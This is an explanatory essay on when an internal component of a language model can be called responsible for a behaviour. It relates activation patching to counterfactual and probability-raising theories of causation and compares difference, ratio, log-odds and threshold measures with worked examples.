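# When is an internal component of a neural network responsible for its behaviour? Counterfactual and probability-raising criteria

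## What does it mean to say that a component caused a behaviour?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the behaviour of a trained neural network by studying the computations inside it. Much of this work is localisation, the search for the internal parts that produce a particular output, such as a correct verb form or a refusal to answer. Researchers usually change one part, run the network, and compare the output with that of an unaltered run. If the behaviour becomes noticeably more or less probable, they call the part a cause of the behaviour, or say that it is responsible for it, without implying blame or intention. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such experiments the "gold standard" for localisation because they identify which internal objects are "causally responsible" for what a model does.

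The method's reasoning comes from the counterfactual theory of causation, which is much older than neural networks and holds, roughly, that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. The theory is harder to apply to language models, because changing one part often shifts the probability of a behaviour without settling whether the behaviour occurs. Calling the part a cause then requires deciding how large the shift must be and what the probability is a probability of.

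### From prompt to token

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. One complete computation from input to scores is called a forward pass.

The pass starts with a lookup table that converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on, each position in the text has its own running vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers change it only by adding their outputs to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

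Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from its attention heads, which work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. Heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. The second addition comes from a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), which treats each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle of that operation are the activations of individual neurons. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole update in one line, with h for the residual stream and ℓ for the layer:

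h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + feed-forward output(ℓ)

A component is any internal part that a researcher can change separately: a neuron, an attention head, the output of a layer, or a direction in the space of activations. Its activation is the value it takes on a given run. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) mostly use "component" more narrowly, for neurons and attention heads, and acknowledge that this is imprecise.

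After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix and obtains one number for each token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. The prediction of the next token comes from the last position, which, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), is the only one with access to the entire input. A function called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If z(i) is the logit of token i,

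p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j.

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax. Only differences between logits matter. For tokens i and j, the difference z(i) − z(j) equals the natural logarithm of the probability of i divided by the probability of j.

The software that runs the model then chooses a token, either by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling) or by taking the one with the highest score (greedy decoding). It appends the token to the text and starts another forward pass. A behaviour that extends over several tokens therefore has a probability too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the probability of a sequence as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before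 it. A refusal can be worded in many ways, so its probability is the sum of these products over every wording that counts as a refusal. Only the random draw involves chance, because the same prompt yields the same numbers up to and including the softmax.

### The counterfactual test

David Hume gave the first explicit version of the counterfactual test in 1748, writing that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He did not develop the idea, and David Lewis first worked it out as a theory in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) presents that theory, an event e causally depends on a distinct event c exactly when two conditionals are true: if c happened, e would happen, and if c did not happen, e would not happen. When both events did happen, the first conditional is automatically true, so only the second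 needs to be checked. Lewis held that this dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

Two restrictions matter for networks. The events must be distinct, meaning that neither is part of the other or implies it. Saying "hello" does not cause one to say "hello" loudly, even though the second would not have happened without the first. Likewise, under greedy decoding, a token's having the highest logit is a poor candidate for the cause of its selection, because being selected just means having the highest logit. Lewis also excluded "backtracking", which is reasoning from a change in an event to a change in its past. Suppose an attention head responds to a singular noun. One might argue that if the head's activation had been different, the noun must have been different, and so the verb would have been different too. This argument shows that the noun matters but does not show whether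 the head does, since the noun might have affected the verb by another route. To find out whether the head matters, we need to hold the past fixed and change only the head.

Applying the counterfactual test to an activation also requires stating what value it would have had instead. Lewis's own examples mostly avoid this difficulty, because the alternative to a gun firing is clear enough: it does not fire. But an activation always has some value, and "if the head had not had this activation" does not specify which other value to consider. Taken literally, the nearest alternative to a vector of several thousand numbers is the same vector with a minute change in one of them, and by that standard almost nothing inside a network would make a difference to anything.

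### Interventions on a network

To carry out the test, a researcher makes an intervention, which means setting a component to a chosen value and letting everything downstream recompute. Philosophers have to imagine this operation for most events, but in a network it takes a few lines of code. A Stanford AI Lab post on causal explanation attributes this to deep learning models being "closed, deterministic systems" whose internal connections can all be inspected. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, similarly calls them complete causal graphs, in which nothing outside the graph contributes to the result. A doctor can't observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change to one activation and know that any difference in the logits comes from that change.

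The Stanford post illustrates the procedure with a small network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two inputs to get an intermediate sum, then adds the third. A program that works this way would, given 1, 3 and 5, have an intermediate sum of 4 and output 9. Given 4, 5 and 6, it would have an intermediate sum of 9 and output 15. Replacing the 4 in the first run with the 9 from the second should make the program output 9 + 5 = 14, a number that neither original run produced. If some hidden state in the network holds the intermediate sum, moving that state from the second run into the first should also make the network output 14. That result would be some evidence that the state holds the sum.

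The researcher knows exactly what changed, but the change may put the network in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

### One activation patch, step by step

Activation patching moves an activation from one run to another. In Mueller's example, which is subject-verb agreement, a competent model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The manager", and the reverse after "The managers". Let the behaviour B be the output "is" after "The manager", and let the component be a single attention head.

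1. Run the network on "The manager" and record the probability of "is". This is the clean run.
2. Run it on "The managers" and store the head's activation. This is the corrupted run, although nothing is wrong with the plural sentence: it serves as the contrast.
3. Run "The manager" again. When the computation reaches the head, overwrite its activation with the stored one, and let all later components compute from there.
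4. Compare the probability of "is" in this patched run with its probability in the clean run.

The prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that the noun is at the same position in both, and should otherwise be as similar as possible. The two subjects here differ in no important way except grammatical number, so any effect of the patch comes from information about grammatical number.

These steps describe noising, in which the researcher patches a corrupted activation into a clean run and checks whether this disrupts the prediction of "is". In denoising, the researcher instead patches the head's activation from "The manager" into the run on "The managers" and checks whether this restores "is". Two prompts and two activations give four possible runs. The probabilities of "is" in this table are invented for illustration.

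| Prompt | Head has its activation from "The manager" | Head has its activation from "The managers" |
|---|---|---|
| "The manager" | 0.60 (clean run) | 0.25 (noising) |
| "The managers" | 0.08 (denoising) | 0.02 (corrupted run) |

The first row gives the two probabilities that everything else depends on. We write p1 for the probability of B with the component at its actual value (here 0.60), and p0 for the probability of B with the component at a comparison value and everything downstream recomputed (here 0.25). The second row compares the same two activations on a different prompt, where "is" was never likely.

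In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) link noising to necessity (whether an activation was needed to maintain the behaviour) and denoising to sufficiency (whether it is enough to restore the behaviour). They warn that neither result implies the other. If the network needs two heads together to produce "is", then noising either head breaks the behaviour, while denoising either alone restores nothing, because the other is still corrupted. Noising is the more direct test of what caused an output that occurred, since it starts from the run that produced the output and takes something away.

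A component's indirect effect is the change in output that patching it produces. Mueller and colleagues define it, for any output measure, as the measure's value when the component has its natural activation minus its value when the researcher has replaced that activation with another. When the measure is the probability of B, the indirect effect is p1 − p0, or 0.35 in the example. Zhang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a component that supports the behaviour has a negative effect in their notation.

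### One run or many

"The short circuit caused the fire" is a claim about one event, and philosophers call this kind of causation token (or actual) causation. "Smoking causes cancer" is a claim about a pattern, called type causation, and it can be true even though many smokers never get cancer. Lewis's theory deals with token causation. "Token" in this sense is unrelated to the tokens of a language model.

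Interpretability researchers often move between the two without saying so. The four steps above concern one output on one run, but published experiments usually repeat such steps over a set of prompts and report the average. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), for instance, averages over 500 prompts to study how a model picks the right name to complete a sentence. An average indirect effect of 0.10 could mean that the head contributes 0.10 on every prompt, or that it contributes 0.50 on a fifth of the prompts and nothing on the rest. In the second case, the head is a poor explanation of most of the outputs that went into the average. Positive and negative effects can also cancel, so a head that matters on nearly every run can have an average effect close to zero.

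A component's general tendency also does not show what it did in a particular case. A head that usually promotes singular verbs may have contributed nothing on a given prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda add that even the general claim is supported only for the prompts the researcher chose, because patching gives no information about behaviour on others.

### The criterion

These pieces fit together into a criterion for a single run. Suppose the network receives prompt x, component C takes the activation c, and behaviour B occurs. Then C's having the value c is responsible for B if

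p1 − p0 > t, where p1 = P(B | x, C = c) and p0 = P(B | x, do(C = c′)).

Here c′ is the comparison value, t is the threshold, and "do" is the standard notation for setting a variable by intervention instead of observing it. When p1 is 1 and p0 is 0, the criterion gives the same result as the simple counterfactual test. Between those extremes, the simple test doesn't settle whether the component caused the behaviour. If p0 is 0.25, for example, the claim that "is" would not have appeared without the head's contribution is false, because it might have appeared anyway.

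No canonical text on neural networks appears to state the criterion in quite this form. The left-hand side is the indirect effect, which interpretability researchers adopted from statistics. The requirement that the rise be sufficiently large comes from Lewis, who amended his theory for chancy events so that the effect's chance without the cause must be "much less" than its actual chance. The rule in Zhang and colleagues' survey is similar, but it uses the absolute size of the change, so a component that strongly suppresses B would also count as critical to B.

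This criterion leaves much to the researcher's choice, starting with the comparison value. If the contrasting prompt were "The owner" instead of "The managers", a head that carries only grammatical number would have nearly the same activation on the original and contrasting prompts, p0 would be close to p1, and the head would fail the test it passed before. The comparison value could also be the head's average activation over a sample of text, or zero. Mueller regards zero as generally unprincipled, except for units whose default value is zero.

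The kind of probability is also unsettled. The 0.60 in the example is a softmax output. If the software samples, 0.60 looks like the chance that "is" will appear. If it decodes greedily, the token with the highest score appears every time, so a patch that lowers "is" from 0.60 to 0.25 may leave the text unchanged, because "is" can still have the highest score. Someone could also read the probability as the degree of belief of an observer who lacks some of the facts about the run.

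The criterion also requires a choice of how to measure the rise in probability, and the size of t depends on that choice. In the table, the head's singular activation raises the probability of "is" by 35 percentage points on the first prompt and by 6 on the second. As a ratio, the second rise is larger, a factor of 4 against 2.4. In the log-odds of "is" against all other tokens, where adding a given amount to a single logit always has the same effect, the two rises are about equal, at roughly 1.5. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with a component that adds 2 to a logit, which can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A threshold of 0.10 on the difference would make the head a cause on the first prompt but not on the second, although its effect on the logits is nearly the same.

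The last choice is what to hold fixed. Zhang and colleagues describe an intervention as one in which all other causal factors stay constant, but these cannot include the components downstream of the change, since the effect has to travel through them. In an ordinary patch, the downstream components all recompute, and some may counteract the change or compensate for it. In a variant called path patching, the researcher lets the altered activation reach only one chosen downstream component. The two experiments can give different values of p0 even with the same head and comparison value.

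## Must a cause raise the probability of its effect, and by how much?

Once a researcher has chosen a prompt, a comparison value and what to hold constant, a patch yields two probabilities, p1 and p0. The researcher must then decide which pairs of values make the component a cause. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much a cause must raise the probability of its effect. Some accept any rise, some require a large one, and others treat causation as a matter of degree and so need no cut-off.

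### Any rise

Philosophers turned to probability because most causes, such as smoking, do not guarantee their effects, which rules out theories on which effects invariably follow their causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits Hans Reichenbach, whose book appeared posthumously in 1956, with the first fully developed theory in which causes raise the probability of their effects. Patrick Suppes independently reached an equivalent definition in *A probabilistic theory of causality* (1970).

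Suppes restated his definitions in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality* (1984). An event C is a "prima facie cause" of a later event E if E is more probable given C than it is overall:

P(E | C) > P(E)

Suppes's definition sets no minimum for how much a cause must raise the probability of its effect. In one of his examples, a Norwegian study of 8,278 men, 19 developed the type of lung cancer under study, a rate of 0.0023. Among the 2,642 men whose diet was low in vitamin A, 14 developed it, a rate of 0.0053. The rise is only 0.3 percentage points, but it is enough to make low intake a prima facie cause of the disease. Suppes thought the result too fragile to justify telling heavy smokers to eat carrots. He saw a prima facie cause as a reason to investigate further.

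Some prima facie causes are spurious. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable, but only because low air pressure produces both. Suppes calls a prima facie cause spurious if we can divide up the earlier possibilities (here, high or low pressure) so that, once we know which one holds, C makes no further difference to the probability of E. He doubted that researchers could ever be sure of having considered every relevant earlier event. In a neural network, they can test a component without doing so, by overwriting its activation. Suppose an attention head responds to singular nouns but no later component uses its output. Across many prompts, its activation will correlate with the output "is", just as a falling barometer does with storms. When researchers overwrite the activation, it no longer depends on the noun, and the probability of "is" does not change, which shows that the head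 is a spurious cause.

Other philosophers compare P(E | C) with the probability of E when C is absent, P(E | not C). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that either inequality holds exactly when the other does, and treats the choice between them as mostly immaterial. That is true as long as any rise counts, but it stops being true once there is a threshold. P(E) is an average of P(E | C) and P(E | not C), weighted by how often C occurs, and so

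P(E | C) − P(E) = P(not C) × [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)].

In the Norwegian data, the left-hand side is 0.0030 and the difference in brackets is 0.0044. For a cause that is present 99% of the time, the left-hand side is a hundredth of the difference in brackets. The same problem arises with comparison values in a network. If a researcher replaces a head's activation with one drawn at random from ordinary text, and the head has a similar activation on most text, the replacement will usually resemble the original and the measured rise will be small. The measured rise for the same head can be large if the replacement comes from a carefully chosen contrasting prompt.

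D. H. Mellor argued that a cause must raise the chance of its effect, but not necessarily by much. He held that causes are evidence for their effects, and in a passage that Beebee quotes, he wrote that a cause which barely raises the chance of its effect is weak evidence for it, "but some evidence nonetheless". Beebee objects that evidence for something doesn't have to raise its chance. An effect, for instance, is evidence for its cause without having made the cause any more likely to happen. If she is right, causes could be evidence for their effects without raising the chance of them, so Mellor's argument doesn't show that they must.

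James Woodward's interventionist theory of 2003 also sets no minimum for how much a cause must change the probability of its effect. Sprenger (2017) explains in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* that, on the interventionist view, one variable causes another exactly when intervening on the first changes the probability of some value of the second. The probability can go up or down, so a component that suppresses a behaviour is also one of its causes. This definition applies to variables rather than the particular values they take on one occasion. An attention head therefore counts as a cause of the output "is" if setting the head to some value would change the probability of "is", even if replacing its activation on the present run with the researcher's chosen value makes no difference.

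*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how interpretability researchers often infer a component's role from the effect of intervening on it. This practice is close to Woodward's view, but it shows only that the component can affect the behaviour. To say that the component's activation was responsible for the behaviour on one run, we need the narrower comparison between p1 and p0.

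### A much smaller chance without the cause

The requirement that an effect's chance be "much less" without its cause comes from Lewis's *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986). He meant less by a large factor, and explicitly rejected reading it as a large difference. If removing a cause would lower the effect's chance from 100% to 10%, he treats that as on a par with a drop from 10% to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%. His test therefore concerns the ratio p1/p0. A criterion based on the difference p1 − p0, such as the one this report began with, would treat these three cases very differently, since the drops are 90, 9 and 0.9 percentage points.

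Lewis also specified that the chance should be measured immediately after the cause, which matters for behaviours that take several tokens. If a component acts while the model is processing a prompt, the relevant p1 is the probability of a refusal at that moment, before the model has sampled any tokens. The probability is much higher once the model has produced "I'm sorry, but I can't", but by then later random draws have contributed to it.

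He chose a factor because of cases like this one. Someone connects a bomb to a randomiser, which sets it off with some probability. If the bomb goes off, connecting it caused the explosion, however low the setting was, because an explosion would have been much less probable still without the bomb. If an effect needed some minimum probability before anything could cause it, someone who set the randomiser below that minimum could not cause an explosion. That is absurd, because a low setting makes it unlikely that the person will cause one, but not impossible. The argument applies equally to rare outputs. If a component raises the probability of a bizarre reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the reply appears, the component is a cause of it.

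A factor is a less useful measure when the behaviour was already likely without the component, because a probability can't exceed 1 and so p1/p0 can't exceed 1/p0. If the behaviour would have had a probability of 0.5 without the component, the factor is at most 2, even if the component makes the behaviour certain. If a cause had to raise the probability by the factor of ten in Lewis's examples, nothing could cause a behaviour that had more than a 10% chance of happening anyway. Lewis did not set a numerical threshold, and later in the same text he requires only that the chance be "sufficiently greater". His theory therefore doesn't clearly settle whether the head that raised the probability of "is" from 0.25 to 0.60, a factor of 2.4, counts as a cause.

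Lewis had another reason for asking what the chance would have been, instead of using conditional probabilities as Suppes did. P(E | not C) has P(not C) as its denominator, so it is undefined whenever C was certain to happen. Lewis had predetermined events in mind, and on a fixed prompt every activation in a network is predetermined. The head takes the same value each time the model reads "The manager", so the probability of "is" given this prompt and some other value of the head is zero divided by zero. The "do" in the definition of p0 avoids this problem because it means that we set the value instead of observing it.

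Some philosophers think that Lewis's test shows only that one event, c, was probably a cause of another, e. Suppose that e had an 88% chance of happening with c and would have had a 3% chance without it. On their view, there is a 97% probability that e would not have happened without c, and only in that case did c cause e. Lewis replied that this assumes a hidden fact about whether e would have happened without c. He saw no good reason to believe in such a fact if e was really a matter of chance. He accepted the objection for events that seem chancy only because they depend on details too small for anyone to discover. Whether the objection holds for a sampled token therefore depends on whether the software's random draw is really a matter of chance or only seems to be.

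Even a generous threshold would not make the test match ordinary judgements in every case. *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation* (Glynn, 2011) notes well-known examples of causes that do not raise the probability of their effects, and of events that raise the probability of others without causing them. Lewis applied the test to each step in a chain of events, so on his account the first event could lower the probability of the last and still be a cause of it.

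### Four measures of the rise

A researcher can compare p1 with p0 by subtracting, by dividing, by comparing log-odds, or by checking whether the component raises the behaviour's probability from below a fixed level L to above it. The table applies each method to a common behaviour, whose probability the component raises from 0.6 to 0.9, and a rare one, whose probability it raises from 0.001 to 0.02.

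| Measure | Formula | 0.9 against 0.6 | 0.02 against 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | p1 − p0 | 0.30 | 0.019 |
| Ratio | p1 / p0 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Change in log-odds | ln[p1/(1 − p1)] − ln[p0/(1 − p0)] | 1.79 | 3.0 |
| Level, with L = 0.5 | p1 > L and p0 < L | no (both above) | no (both below) |

The odds of the common behaviour rise from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 0.9/0.1 = 9, a factor of 6, whose natural logarithm is 1.79. The odds of the rare behaviour rise by a factor of about 20.4, whose natural logarithm is 3.0.

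Suppose the thresholds are 0.1 for the difference, 2 for the ratio and 1 for the log-odds. The component then counts as a cause of only the common behaviour under the difference, only the rare behaviour under the ratio, both under the log-odds, and neither under the level test. Changing the thresholds can change these verdicts, but the common case will still rank higher by difference and the rare case higher by ratio.

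The rare case matters because many of the behaviours that worry people most, such as a model giving dangerous instructions, are rare. In a million conversations where the component could act, we would expect the behaviour in 20,000 with the component in place and in 1,000 without it. The difference, 19,000, is the number of occurrences we would expect to prevent by removing the component, which a developer can weigh against any damage the removal does. The ratio, 20 to 1, means that 95% of the occurrences are in excess of the number expected without the component. For the common behaviour, the excess is only a third of the occurrences. So if the behaviour has just occurred and we want to know whether the component was responsible, the ratio seems more relevant than the difference.

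However, the ratio has a serious defect: it depends on whether we describe the outcome positively or negatively. Another of Suppes's examples uses 818 cases from an early study of cholera. Of 279 inoculated people, 3 caught the disease, and of 539 uninoculated people, 66 did. The probability of escaping cholera was 0.989 with inoculation and 0.878 without it, a ratio of only 1.13. But the probability of catching cholera was 0.122 without inoculation and 0.011 with it, a ratio of 11. With a threshold of 2, we would have to say that going without inoculation caused people to catch cholera, but that inoculation did not cause anyone to escape it. Similarly, if a component raises the probability that a model refuses a dangerous request from 0.98 to 0.999, the ratio for refusing is only 1.02, but the model is 20 times as likely to comply without the component. The difference in probability (0.019)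 and the change in log-odds (3.0) are the same size under both descriptions and only switch sign.

Log-odds match the way a network adds up its scores, but they can make negligible changes look large. A component that raises the probability of an output from one in a billion to one in ten million changes the log-odds by 4.6, more than in either case in the table, even though the output remains extremely rare. The ratio of the two probabilities, which is 100, also exaggerates the change.

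Sprenger argues that the difference is the right measure of causal strength. His main premise concerns what happens when we widen the effect by counting a further outcome as part of it. The cause's strength should go up if the cause makes the added outcome more probable, go down if it makes it less probable, and otherwise stay the same. He also assumes that strength is a continuous function of p1 and p0 that never falls as p1 rises and never rises as p0 rises. He proves that any measure meeting these conditions must be a difference between the two probabilities, or at least must rank causes in the same order as that difference does. (The level test does not even qualify as a candidate, because it jumps abruptly at L.)

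An example about refusals shows what the premise rules out. Suppose that a component raises the probability of a refusal beginning "I can't" from 0.10 to 0.30, and of one beginning "I'm sorry" from 0.20 to 0.30. If we count only "I can't", the difference in probability is 0.20, the ratio is 3 and the change in log-odds is 1.35. If we count both openings, the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.60, so the difference grows to 0.30, but the ratio falls to 2 and the change in log-odds falls to 1.25. Measured by the ratio or the log-odds, the component becomes less of a cause of refusal when we include another kind of refusal that it also promotes, which is awkward.

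A defender of the ratio can reply that the fall is correct. The component tripled the probability of one opening and raised the other by only half, so the figure for both together should lie in between. Sprenger's premise is more convincing for a behaviour like refusal, which covers many possible texts, than for the choice of a single token. He limits his conclusion to causal strength as a guide to what interventions will achieve, and leaves open whether the same measure suits actual causation and responsibility. A developer deciding whether to remove a component therefore has good reason to use the difference, but Sprenger's argument does not show that the difference determines what was responsible for a particular output.

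### Degrees of causation without a cut-off

If every threshold looks arbitrary, we can report how strong a cause is without setting a threshold. Sprenger's measure can be used this way, and other theories grade causes by something other than a change in probability.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) bases the grading of causes on what is normal. In one example, a homeowner goes on holiday during hot, dry weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and the flowers die. They would have survived if the weather had been different or if the neighbour had watered them. Since p1 is 1 and p0 is 0 for both factors, none of the four measures can distinguish them. Yet some philosophers count the weather as a cause but not the neighbour's inaction, while others disagree. Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. Two people can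 then agree about everything that would have happened under different conditions and still disagree about causes, because they rank the situations differently. On this account, what people call "the" cause is the best of several causes.

Their framework leaves open which considerations should determine the ranking. It also uses deterministic equations, because probabilistic ones would have made the definitions rather complicated. It therefore does not directly cover a head that raises a probability from 0.25 to 0.60. One could still adapt the idea by treating a network's state as more normal the more often ordinary text produces it. Two heads with the same p1 and p0 might then deserve different grades if one was compared with an activation that the model often has and the other with one that it never has.

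In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) consider systems of interacting elements, including artificial neural networks. They aim to find every cause and effect linking one state of a system to the next and to give each link a strength. To do this, they average over every possible state of the other elements, with equal weight for each, whereas activation patching lets the components outside the patch take whatever values the prompt and the patch give them. Suppose a unit switches on only if both of its inputs are on, and both are. If we set one input to "on" and leave the other as it is, the unit is certain to switch on. If we instead average over both states of the other input, the probability is 0.5, which describes what the first input can do by itself, whatever its surroundings.

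The averaging would be hard to apply to a language model. The framework is for elements with discrete states, and even fifty on-off elements have about 10^15 joint states. A transformer's activations are long lists of nearly continuous values, so a researcher would have to decide which activations count as possible before averaging over them.

Lewis later moved to a different theory, in which a cause influences whether, when and how its effect happens. Goh (2020) argues in *Strevens's Counterexample to Lewis's "Causation as Influence", and Degrees of Causation* that this theory does not properly account for degrees of causation, even though influence can be greater or smaller.

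A circuit is a small set of components that carries out a behaviour. Someone describing one still has to choose which components to include, even if they report degrees.

### Why nearly everything has some effect

The best argument for a threshold is that few components of a transformer have exactly zero effect on the output. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The softmax then divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary, so a change in any token's logit alters the probability of "is", unless several changes cancel out. Some components do have zero effect. For example, the last layer's output at an earlier position cannot affect the next token, because no attention head remains to carry it to the final position. But a model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons has 36,864 neurons at each position, and most of the active ones will shift the probability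 of "is" at least slightly. Calling them all causes does not help explain how the model produced the verb.

The threshold here serves to pick out the effects worth mentioning, not to rule out chance, which is the usual statistical reason for having one. In the vitamin A study, 19 cases of cancer could have fallen unevenly between the two groups by luck. But for the next token after a single prompt, the network computes p1 and p0 directly, so a difference of 0.0001 is a real effect of the patch if it exceeds the computer's rounding error.

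Even for selecting interesting causes, the size of the increase in probability is of limited use. Lewis accepted that the Big Bang is a cause of every later event, including every death, although it did not kill anyone. Some components of a language model are similar. If we remove an early layer's entire output, the model may produce nonsense on any prompt, so p0 will be near zero for almost every behaviour and the layer will pass any threshold we choose.

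Lewis himself uses a property he calls insensitivity to explain why the Big Bang is not a killer. A shot at point-blank range would kill its victim even if many details of the situation were different. By contrast, a letter of recommendation might lead, through a series of displaced job-seekers and a chance marriage, to the births and eventually the deaths of people who would otherwise never have existed. The writer is a cause of those deaths, but nearly any small change along the way would have prevented them. Researchers can check for something like insensitivity by rewording a prompt and seeing whether a component still has its effect. This would filter out a head that matters only for one exact sentence, but not the early layer, which matters for every sentence. Excluding the layer requires comparing its effect on the behaviour with its effect on other behaviours.

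Thresholds can also leave out components that an explanation needs. Mueller examined how Pythia 70M, a small language model, predicts "4" after a list numbered 1, 2 and 3. Marks and colleagues had already described a circuit for this behaviour in 2024, using sparse features, which are directions in activation space that tend to be easier to interpret than single neurons. The circuit contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no earlier features leading into it. The method had kept only features with enough influence on the final output, so the circuit did not explain how the model recognised a sequence.

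Mueller ran the same method again, but measured effects on the layer 3 feature instead of on the output. This revealed a chain of earlier features. Some in the first layer respond to particular numbers, some in the next layer to runs of numbers in any order, and some in the layer after that to increasing runs. The search also found features that respond to numbers inside bracketed citations, which probably reflect the sample texts more than the way the model counts. Including every such local influence would make the graph too large to interpret.

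Mueller therefore ties the choice to the researcher's purpose. Someone who wants to edit or prune a model may need only the components that directly affect its output. Including at least some components whose influence is local helps to predict how the model will behave on new kinds of text. On this view, no single threshold separates causes from everything else, and the same component can belong in one explanation but not another.

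### Fifty small contributions

The strongest argument against a threshold is that many effects, each too small to pass it, can together determine the output. Suppose a model is choosing between "is" and "are", and fifty components each add 0.1 to the logit difference in favour of "is". The rest of the network contributes −2.5. The total is 50 × 0.1 − 2.5 = 2.5, which gives "is" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2.5) = 0.924. Removing a component here means subtracting its 0.1 and leaving everything else unchanged.

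| Components removed | Logit difference | Probability of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 26 | −0.1 | 0.475 |
| 50 | −2.5 | 0.076 |

Removing any one component lowers the probability by 0.007. The ratio is 1.008 and the change in log-odds is 0.1, so each component meets none of the thresholds we used earlier. A researcher who tested the components one at a time would conclude that none of the fifty was responsible for "is", even though the model would almost certainly have produced "are" if all fifty had been removed.

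Adding up the individual effects does not solve the problem if we measure them as differences in probability. Fifty drops of roughly 0.007 add up to about 0.37, less than half of the joint drop of 0.85. The sum falls short because the effect of removing one component depends on how many others are present. With 25 already gone, removing one more lowers the probability by 0.025, over three times as much as removing the first. In log-odds, each component contributes 0.1 regardless of the others, and the fifty contributions add up to exactly the joint drop of 5. This is a good reason to prefer log-odds when dividing responsibility among components that push the same logit, even though the difference in probability works better when one behaviour can be worded in several ways.

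A defender of the threshold can reasonably say that the cause is the whole group, and Albantakis and colleagues likewise look for causes that consist of several elements acting together. But smaller groups also meet the threshold. If the threshold is a difference of 0.1, any ten of the fifty components are enough, and there are about ten billion such groups. Every component belongs to at least one of them, so if membership makes a component partly responsible, then components with very small individual effects are still partly responsible.

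Whether a component counts as a cause also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. If the fifty components are neurons in one feed-forward layer, a researcher may find a powerful cause by patching the whole layer but none by patching single neurons. The architecture doesn't determine which unit is right. Williams and colleagues describe a related difficulty with sparse features. The same activations split into more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's choices, and researchers lack a principled way to decide between the results. They argue that a network need not have one true decomposition, and that different divisions may be useful for different purposes. If so, a threshold such as 0.1 has a fixed meaning only once we specify the size of component it applies to.

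Removing large groups can make the results hard to interpret. Lewis warned that it is difficult to say what would have happened without an entire economic depression, because a world without it is so far from the actual one that we lose control over what to hold fixed. He thought it much easier to say which bankruptcies depended on which smaller events within the depression. In the arithmetic above, removing all fifty contributions avoids this problem because they just add up. In a real network, later layers would receive a residual stream unlike any that occurred in training, and this might cause part of the change in output.

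A threshold is therefore easier to defend as a rule about which components to report than as a condition for being a cause. Each of the fifty components contributes to "is" in the same way as a single component that adds 5 would, only by a smaller amount.

### When the highest score always wins

In one setting, greedy decoding, a threshold is part of the system itself. The model outputs "is" exactly when the logit for "is" exceeds the highest logit among the other tokens, so the output changes where the difference between the two passes through zero. With only two candidates, this is the level test with L = 0.5, and the decoding rule sets that value.

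When the two most probable words are nearly tied, a very small effect can decide which one the model writes. If the logit of "is" exceeds that of "are" by 0.05 and a component contributes 0.1 to that margin, removing the component lowers the probability of "is" from 0.512 to 0.488, and the model writes "are". Another component might raise the probability of "is" from 0.60 to 0.99 without changing the text. If the behaviour we want to explain is the word that appeared, only the first component passes the counterfactual test, despite its smaller effect. The changed word also becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so the rest of the text can change too.

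With more than two candidate tokens, the output no longer changes at a fixed probability. Suppose that "is" has a probability of 0.40, "was" has 0.35, and all other tokens share the rest. A patch that moves "is" to 0.38 and "was" to 0.42 changes the output, even though "is" drops by only 0.02 and was already below 0.5. To find out whether a patch changes the word, researchers should therefore compare the logits of the leading tokens rather than apply a cut-off to the probability of one of them.

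Lewis used his bomb example to argue that an event with a low chance can still have a cause. That argument does not count against this kind of level, because under greedy decoding "is" appears every time. Its chance of appearing is therefore 1, not the softmax value of 0.40. Removing the component lowers that chance to 0, which passes Lewis's test and every other test we have considered.

Lewis held that a chance event can have a cause, but that nothing explains why it happened rather than not. On his view, if the software samples the next word, a head may be a cause of "is" without explaining why the model wrote "is" rather than "are". Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the word with the highest score, so a head whose contribution puts "is" ahead does help to explain why the model wrote "is" rather than "are".

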